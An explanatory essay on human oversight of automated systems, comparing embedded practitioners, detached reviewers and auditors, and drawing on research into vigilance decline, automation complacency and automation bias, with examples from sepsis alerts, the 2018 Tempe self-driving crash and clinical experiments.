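# Overseeing automated systems by taking part in the work, and the limits of routine review

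## What it means to oversee an automated system

Human oversight of an automated system means watching the system and stepping in when it errs. Pilots oversee autopilots, plant operators oversee the controllers that run industrial processes, and nurses oversee software that flags patients who may be getting worse. Psychologists and engineers have studied this work since the mid-twentieth century, at first mostly in control rooms and cockpits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds to this definition that someone must be explicitly assigned the task, and that oversight succeeds only if it makes harm rarer or milder, so a person's presence alone is not enough.

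A few years ago, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were not working well and the fluids could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story largely from Hart's side, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The sepsis flag may have been correct, but it was a mistake to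 conclude from it that this patient should get fluids.

Suppose the hospital had also employed a clerk to approve each sepsis alert before it reached the ward, and an auditor to read the alert log six months later. The clerk would have seen low blood pressure and a risk score consistent with it, and would have had no reason to reject the alert unless the screen also showed the catheter.

The auditor would have come too late to help this woman but could have learned things that Hart could not see. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Only 13% to 26% of the encounters it then flagged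 were sepsis, depending on the site. The threshold was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so the same score meant different things in different hospitals. Records can also expose a fault in what a model has learned. A study described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that Epic's model partly picked up clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis from the data they had entered, although at the bedside such a flag looks like an independent second opinion.

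### Three arrangements

Hart was an embedded practitioner, someone who oversees the system while doing the work it takes part in. The clerk is a detached reviewer, who approves or rejects the system's outputs without doing the work. The auditor carries out a formal audit, in which someone outside the daily work periodically examines records, tests or procedures against stated criteria.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier work four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The clerk has a reject button but knows very little about the patient. The auditor may know a great deal about the system but can do nothing for the patient. Hart knew what mattered, but his power to act on it was unreliable. He could refuse an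 order, and it was only by luck that a doctor was within earshot when he did.

These labels describe a person's role in the work, and one person can have two roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also corrects its reports. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a composite nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who cares for patients and fixes AI-written chart summaries on the same shift. They found that nurses often get no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

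Doing the work does not prevent box-ticking review either, in which a reviewer records approval with little or no examination of what is being approved. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. Rules can lead to much the same result even when the reviewer is attentive. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for her patient's leukemia. Overriding it required a doctor's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the alert directed, at some risk of infection to him. Her examination of the alert did not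 change what happened, and a log that held only the alert and the blood draw would look the same as if she had never thought about it.

### Two claims

One claim, called the practitioner claim here, is that people who do the work oversee it better than formal auditors do. In its strongest form, the claim is that practitioners see things that never enter the written record, which is all an auditor has, and see them while there is still time to act. Doing the work also keeps up the skill they need to act.

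Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, distinguish work-as-imagined, the version in procedures and designs, from work-as-done, and argue that the two never fully match. People close the gap by adjusting how they work. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every heart-bypass case because they could not otherwise follow rapid changes in blood pressure. In their view, the variability that managers treat as a source of error keeps the system running, and breaking a rule can be safer than following it in unusual situations. An auditor who checked Hart's shift against the sepsis protocol would have found a deviation.

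Some people who build or study medical algorithms agree that clinicians have information the models lack. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, went further and said that when a doctor and a nurse disagree, one should believe the nurse. None of this evidence measures how practitioners compare with auditors. Hollnagel and Dekker argue from cases, and Hart's story was published because he turned out to have a point.

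Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that oversight cannot rest on the user alone. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps), they conclude that setting limits beforehand, monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards are each necessary but limited. They call for audit rights and independent review alongside the user's own efforts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the awkwardness of bringing in such systems to overcome the imperfections of human experts and then appointing those same experts as overseers, as organisations often do.

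The erosion claim holds that when detached reviewers routinely approve outputs, they lose the attention that review depends on. The strong version attributes this to more than fatigue. Each time reviewers approve a correct output, they learn that checking it was unnecessary, and they learn this faster when the system is more reliable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who keep their title but can no longer judge for themselves in practice. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, takes a similar view of people who police AI agents.

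Most of the doubts concern what the evidence measures. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) criticized researchers for blaming ignored warnings on "alert fatigue" without defining it well. They separated two possible mechanisms: clinicians may have too much to do, or repetition of the same alert may have dulled them to it. Only the second fits the claim that repeated review erodes attention. If the problem is overload, fewer alerts or more staff should fix it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most studies of oversight either use artificial checking tasks or are purely conceptual, and that research on how people oversee systems in real work is only beginning. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also notes that operators do sometimes catch the machine's errors.

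### Bainbridge's argument

Both claims trace back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper covers process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

She argues that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes handling abnormal conditions. The operator must now monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

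Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they lose that skill if they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall that knowledge readily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never acquire. Such a loss of skill is usually called deskilling.

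The operator also needs to know what the process is doing and where it is heading, which researchers call situation awareness. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has just been called in by an alarm hasn't had that time.

Bainbridge thought that asking a person to monitor an automated system was nearly hopeless. Laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Making operators keep a log was a traditional way to enforce attention, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing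 what they are".

Even a fully alert operator cannot retrace the computer's decisions in real time, because the plant installed the computer to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is a doubtful standard for accepting them. Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", that is, for someone running the process by hand.

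That sentence is the best support for the practitioner claim, though her paper also limits it. She noted that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables their task makes them look at, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in the others. Hart saw the catheter because his task took him to the patient's body, but nothing in that task would have shown him the alert's false-alarm rate. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Participation also takes effort, so it needs staff.

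The evidence fits the erosion claim less closely. The half-hour limit comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas a clerk who approves alerts has something to do every few seconds. Her remark about the log is closer to the clerk's situation, but it is an observation, and the paper gives no measurements to support it. She proposed practice on simulators or a short period of manual control in every shift. She suspected that the most successful systems, which need intervention least often, would need the largest investment in training.

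### Counting what slips through

Testing either claim requires measuring the overseer's detection rate and false overrides. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the overseer catches. A false override occurs when the overseer replaces a correct output with a wrong one, as Hart would have done by refusing fluids to a patient who needed and could tolerate them. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Someone who steps in on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also make more false overrides.

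The errors an overseer fails to catch come in two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. Giving Hart's patient the fluids would have been one. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used, four in ten sepsis cases raised no flag before onset, and a nurse who took the lack of a flag as an all-clear would miss them. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the first version of Epic's model missed more, catching 33% of cases among admitted patients at standard settings. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output or lack of output against other available evidence, underlies both forms.

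If a system produces N outputs, a share p of them wrong, and the overseer's detection rate is d, then

errors that slip through = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose a hospital's automated system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 100 errors misses 40. If the hospital then buys a better system that gets only 0.5% wrong, the reviewer sees errors half as often and may become less careful. If the reviewer now catches only 15% of the 50 errors, 42 or 43 get through, slightly more than before.

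| | Wrong outputs | Caught | Slip through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% wrong, reviewer catches 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5% wrong, reviewer catches 15% | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 |

The new machine makes half as many errors, but slightly more errors reach patients than before. It would leave fewer errors than the old machine if the reviewer caught more than 20% of them, and at the original detection rate of 60% it would leave only 20. Once the machine's error rate falls below 0.4%, fewer than 40 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, so the total cannot be worse than before even if the reviewer stops looking. So even if the erosion claim is entirely true, whether a better machine leads to worse results depends on how fast attention falls compared with the error rate.

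The formula treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out false overrides, which anyone judging whether a human adds value would have to subtract. It does show which variable each arrangement affects. Practitioners and reviewers affect d, one output at a time. An audit can lower p for future outputs if somebody responds by retraining the system or moving its threshold.

Learning what d is may also require an audit. In the second row of the table, the reviewer's record shows seven or eight rejections in 10,000 outputs. A perfect reviewer would leave the same record if only 0.075% of the machine's outputs were wrong. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to examine a sample of the outputs that the reviewer approved.

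## How attention drifts from a machine that is usually right

The hospital example assumed that a reviewer becomes less careful as the machine improves. Psychologists have measured falls in detection since the 1940s and found two separate processes behind them. In the vigilance decrement, people who watch for rare signals get worse at detecting them the longer they watch, so a radar operator can miss a blip while staring at the screen. In automation complacency, people check an automated system less than its actual error rate and the stakes call for, typically because they have other things to do. For example, a busy pilot can miss a failing gauge by not looking at it.

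### Long watches

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated the vigilance decrement in 1948 with his Clock Test. Observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after about half an hour, according to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention* (2026), an online summary of this research.

An observer can start to miss signals because she has become less able to tell them from the background, or because she can still tell them apart but wants stronger evidence before she responds. In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman found that the ability to tell them apart declines only when the task requires holding information in memory and events come quickly. The clerk who approves sepsis alerts meets both conditions if she has to remember the approval criteria and judge an alert every few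 seconds. The vigilance research may therefore apply to her, even though her screen is never empty.

Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. Even if that is right, an employer still needs to know how many errors a person will miss, which depends on the task.

### Other things to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand. An automatic routine detected malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

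The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. When participants only had to monitor the systems, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability changed.

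That last result separates complacency from the vigilance decrement. If the cause were tiredness from watching, participants who only watched should have done worse too. The experiment also complicates the strong version of the erosion claim, that a machine's good record causes the loss of attention. Some participants in the steady condition worked with a routine that performed poorly throughout, so predictability may matter as much as a good record.

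The effect doesn't appear in every study. Results from a simulated air-traffic-control task did not support researchers' expectation that people would be less alert and detect conflicts between aircraft less efficiently when a computer helped to look for them.

Seventeen years later, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention, and that similar attentional processes contribute to automation bias. They also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

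This is a problem for the practitioner claim. A nurse with several patients is like the participants who had three jobs at once, and the clerk, who only reviews alerts, is like those who had one. If the result carried over directly, the clerk would be the better monitor. But the participants could learn nothing from the fuel task about the malfunctions they were missing, whereas a nurse's other work often concerns the same patient as the alert. Examining the woman took Hart's attention off the software, but he learned from the examination why she should not be given fluids in response to its flag.

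People who pay less attention to a machine should often look at it less too. Researchers have looked for this in cars that steer and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, but others did not. Eye movements are also an imperfect measure of attention, since people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

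### How much checking is enough

Checking a reliable machine less often may be the right thing to do. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study human supervision of machines, made this objection in 2000. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss some. To prove it, one has to work out that rate and show that the operator checked less often.

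Suppose that a check takes 1 minute and catches 80% of errors, and that a missed error costs 200 minutes to put right. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, a check saves p × 0.8 × 200 minutes on average, or 160p. It pays for itself only if

160p > 1, that is, if p > 0.625%

At an error rate of 1%, each check takes 1 minute and saves 1.6 minutes on average. At 0.5% it saves only 0.8, so checking 10,000 outputs would take 10,000 minutes and save 8,000. A person who checked none of them would let 50 errors through but would have made the best use of her time, even though an investigator who came across one of those errors might well call her complacent.

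The threshold also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If she catches only 15% of them, as in the hospital example, a one-minute check is worth doing only if the error rate is above 3.3%.

All this assumes that the checker also bears the loss. Suppose instead that, of the 200 minutes lost to a missed error, the checker loses 10 and a patient or customer loses 190. Checking now saves the checker time only if more than 12.5% of outputs are wrong. At an error rate of 1%, each check she skips saves her an average of 0.92 minutes, but the other person loses an average of 1.52. At error rates between 0.625% and 12.5%, she saves time by skipping checks that would save time for the two of them combined.

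| Who bears the 200-minute loss | Checking pays the checker when the error rate is above |
| --- | --- |
| The checker bears all of it | 0.625% |
| The checker bears 10 minutes, someone else 190 | 12.5% |

There may be nothing wrong with this checker's attention, and telling her to concentrate would not change the calculation. Making her bear more of the loss would change it, but an employer can make her bear too much. If the blame and paperwork for each missed error were as bad for her as losing 2,000 minutes, she would keep checking until the error rate fell to 0.0625%, a tenth of the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile.

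The calculation also treats the error rate as known. People learn it partly by checking, so someone who stops checking entirely will be slow to notice if it rises. At an error rate of 0.5%, checking one output in 20 would mean 500 checks in 10,000 outputs, which would take 100 minutes more than they saved. The checker would find about two errors. If the rate jumped to 3%, they would find about 12 and know that something had changed. This is a good reason to keep checking some outputs even below the threshold.

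Moray and Inagaki's objection also applies to the 1993 experiment, which showed that people with a steady routine caught fewer failures than people with a changing one. To show that the people with a steady routine checked too little, one would have to weigh the failures they missed against any gains they made on the tracking and fuel tasks.

### Better machines, harder failures

Even if people are right to check a good machine less, they may be less able to respond when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested for this trade-off. Each experiment compared two or more degrees of automation, from displays that gather information to systems that choose an action and carry it out. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

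More automation correlated with better performance while the machine worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the farther it falls. The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. Software for nurses makes the same shift when it goes from showing how a patient's blood pressure is changing to recommending fluids.

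These correlations show the direction of the effect but little about its size, because the method treated two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly and ignored how far apart they were. Jamieson and Skraaning, who separately examined the findings from complex work environments, doubt that such rankings can support conclusions about how automation affects performance. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people took over by hand, and most of the 18 used students. The number of other tasks people had did not seem to matter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competing tasks cause the problem. Perhaps taking over a task requires skill and an understanding of the situation as well as attention, and automation can weaken all three.

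Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* applies a similar idea to AI. In its mathematical model, a recruiter sees a machine's score for a job candidate and can follow it or study the application herself, which takes effort C. Studying the application always gives the right answer, but it is worth the effort only if the candidate's chance of being good, given the score, is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, she studies only candidates whose chances are between 10% and 90%. A more precise machine puts more candidates outside this range, so she studies fewer applications.

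As the machine improves, the combined accuracy of recruiter and machine follows a U-shape. Accuracy is perfect when the machine is useless, because she studies every application and is always right, and again when the machine is perfect and she doesn't need to study any. In between, she sometimes accepts the machine's errors. She is still doing what is best for herself, as in Moray and Inagaki's argument. But the U-shape depends on the assumption that she never errs when she tries, which Dell'Acqua made to simplify the mathematics.

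He then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested the candidates in mathematics, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters received an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or practically perfect, and he told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the other 32 counted.

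| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI did slightly better than those with the stronger one, but the gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, the gap was on the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. That difference arose because recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters with no AI. Those with the stronger AI spent about as long as the unaided group, so they hardly "fell asleep" compared with normal work. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, Dell'Acqua's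 other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% accurate AI would have done better without the recruiters. A recruiter who paid no attention and accepted every recommendation would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters were right 74% of the time, so per 100 applications they must have wrongly overridden the AI about 11 more times than they corrected it. This looks like misplaced confidence in their own judgement, because too little checking can't explain it, and even with the practically perfect AI they were wrong about 15% of the time.

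Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some". He suspects the wording may have mattered more than the numbers, and he expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if somebody repeats the experiment. He is more optimistic that the difference in time and effort would remain.

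A paper from May 2026 proposes a more direct test, in which 200 people would look for phishing attempts with the help of an AI. The test would measure whether a long run of correct answers from the AI makes people worse at catching its next mistake. The paper contains the design and hypotheses but no results.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysed footage from a camera that faced her. For 34% of the time that the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Her final look down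 began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five, while the car travelled nearly 100 metres.

The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, switching between them. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second at that point because engineers worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. The design also gave the operator no warning during that second. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

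About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the operator that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. But Uber was also relying on her to notice dangers without an alert, on a route its test cars had driven about 50,000 times.

The crash looks more like complacency than a vigilance decrement. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less time than it took for detection to decline on Mackworth's test, and the operator had a programme to watch, though she had chosen it herself. Her incentives were also skewed against checking, because each look at the road meant missing a moment of the programme, while the worst of the harm from a missed error fell on someone outside the car. Still, it is hard to imagine an error rate low enough to justify looking away for five seconds at 44 miles an hour.

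The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency as one of the contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, thinks this ranks the causes in the wrong order. In his view, 72 routine trips along the route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and the term "automation complacency" wrongly attributes the fault to the driver's state of mind.

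"Inevitable" goes too far, since she did not have to stream a television show, but Green is right that a different operator would have faced the same long, uneventful drives. Uber had also made the job harder by removing a second operator from its cars, and it rarely reviewed its recordings of operators. If this operator had behaved the same way on earlier trips, an auditor could have discovered it from a sample of the footage before the fatal crash. After the crash, Uber put the second operator back and began to monitor operators' attentiveness in real time.

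### Bringing attention back

In the 1993 simulation, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability changed every ten minutes. Employers can hardly copy this directly, because making a machine less reliable adds errors. If the hospital let its improved system's error rate swing between 0.5% and 1.5%, the system would make about 100 errors in 10,000 outputs instead of 50, and the reviewer would have to catch more than 57.5% of them for patients to be better off. Dell'Acqua suggests that firms could tailor AI to keep people engaged, even if it then performs less well, but his own accuracy figures only weakly support that trade-off.

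First-hand experience of failures seems more practical. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, which is not so surprising, since practice with a reliable machine mostly teaches people that it is reliable. When experimenters let people see the machine make mistakes during training, those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used this kind of training, so they don't show whether it would reduce the trade-off.

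People can also take the task back at intervals, as Bainbridge proposed. In later flight simulations, Parasuraman and his colleagues returned the monitoring task to people for ten minutes, and those people were better at catching failures once the automation resumed. The operator in Tempe had also driven manually before the crash, but only for about ten seconds before she switched the automation back on. Longer spells of manual work take up time that the automation was supposed to save. If the machine is better at the task, they also lead to some extra mistakes while the person practises.

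## Why reviewers accept wrong answers from a machine

In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues tested how pilots responded to an engine fire in a flight simulator. An electronic checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots who used it followed the advice, even though other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). Inattention doesn't easily explain this result, because an engine fire gives a pilot strong reason to be alert.

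Mosier spent the following years studying such errors with the social psychologist Linda Skitka. In 1998 they and their colleagues described automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the machine's answer instead of finding out for themselves. The more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors. In a later experiment, students using a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it failed to report. They also followed its wrong advice, although it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

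Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a checker who bears more of the loss has more reason to check. Believing that computers make better decisions than people was only weakly related to commission errors in this experiment, although it had strongly predicted them in earlier work, where the contrary information was easy to get.

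*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes a passage in which Skitka and her colleagues argued that automated cues discourage people from seeking other information and from thinking hard about the information they have. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the other.

### How the machine's answer takes over

Suppose a pathologist working alone would estimate that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, but an AI shows her an estimate of 60% before she starts. She examines the image properly, but with that number in mind, and settles on 52%. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information we receive. She might instead glance at the image, find 60% plausible and move on. Or she might count the cells, arrive at 40%, and then trust the AI's figure over her own.

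Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that was within reach. This resembles complacency, and can amount to negligence when the stakes are high. In strong automation bias, people know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. This is a form of deference, in which they treat the machine's judgement as more credible than their own because it comes from a machine.

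Evidence counts as within reach only if a person with the right training could, with enough thought, have recognised that it contradicted the machine. A clerk who approves a sepsis alert with no way of seeing the patient's catheter is therefore not biased, however bad the outcome.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a reviewer's trust in an AI should match what the system can actually do. A doctor who is unsure of her own reading may be right to defer to an AI that has served her well, but how confident she feels doesn't settle whether she is. They imagine a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer defers to it because it is usually accurate, even though he knows that people with such incomes are underrepresented in its data, which is a good reason to distrust it in this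 case.

They also cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people decided whether to cooperate with another player after studying that player's record. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice. When they received advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI, 44% did. The same advice from a human expert made no significant difference.

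Doctors can also fail to use evidence they didn't have to look for. In a Russian-language news report, Khusainov (2026) describes two online experiments by Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute with a total of 223 physicians. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI sorted each patient into a group that would supposedly respond better or worse, and after each decision the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the classification although the recoveries contradicted it, and in one experiment they failed to recognise that the drug did nothing. The problem was harder to notice than a gauge reading, because a physician had to keep track of recovery rates in both groups, with and without the drug.

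### Counting abandoned judgements

Researchers measure commission errors as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and omission errors as the share of unflagged problems that people miss. They need a comparison group to tell how much of either error rate is due to the automation. In Mosier's simulator, about 75% of pilots using an electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, but so did a quarter of those using a traditional one, so the electronic checklist accounts for about 50 percentage points. In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no computer support.

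A more exact method is to record people's judgement before they see the advice, then count how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first did the task without AI, then repeated it two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they did half of the images under time pressure.

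The second round produced 560 estimates. In 67 of them, experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their earlier judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 38 of these switches replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one and 29 were improvements. Those 38 are about 7% of all the estimates, within the 6% to 11% range that earlier studies found in other branches of medicine.

A reviewer with good judgement could still produce a rate of 7%. Suppose she has to answer yes or no, is right in 80 of 100 cases on her own, and adopts the AI's answer whenever they disagree. If her errors and the AI's are independent, the results depend on the AI's accuracy as follows.

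| AI is right in | Correct answers she abandons | Wrong answers the AI corrects | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 of 100 cases | 8 | 18 | 10 more right |
| 60 of 100 cases | 32 | 12 | 20 fewer right |

With the better AI, the reviewer abandons a correct judgement in 8% of cases, but she would do worse if she never followed its advice. If she ignored the AI completely, her commission rate would be no higher than that of someone working alone, but she would miss all 18 corrections. A study must therefore also measure how often people accept correct advice.

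Chance could explain the pathologists' slight loss, a split of 38 to 29, since 67 coin tosses would often come out at least as unevenly. Some of their estimates would probably have changed over two weeks even without AI. Their performance improved overall in the AI round, but practice may have contributed because everyone worked alone first.

For estimates on a scale, researchers can also measure how far people move. If I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

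weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The pathologist would have said 40%, saw advice of 60% and settled on 52%. She moved 12 of the 20 percentage points toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it completely. In earlier research on advice, people moved about 30% of the way on average, but general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%.

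Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. They read this as moderate anchoring, but a weight near one half does not prove bias, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a good policy. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, which is also partly reasonable, since experts in a hurry have less reason to trust themselves. It did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth than without time pressure.

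### Doctors given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

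| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each drop in accuracy reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Even so, the most experienced group rated fewer than half correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

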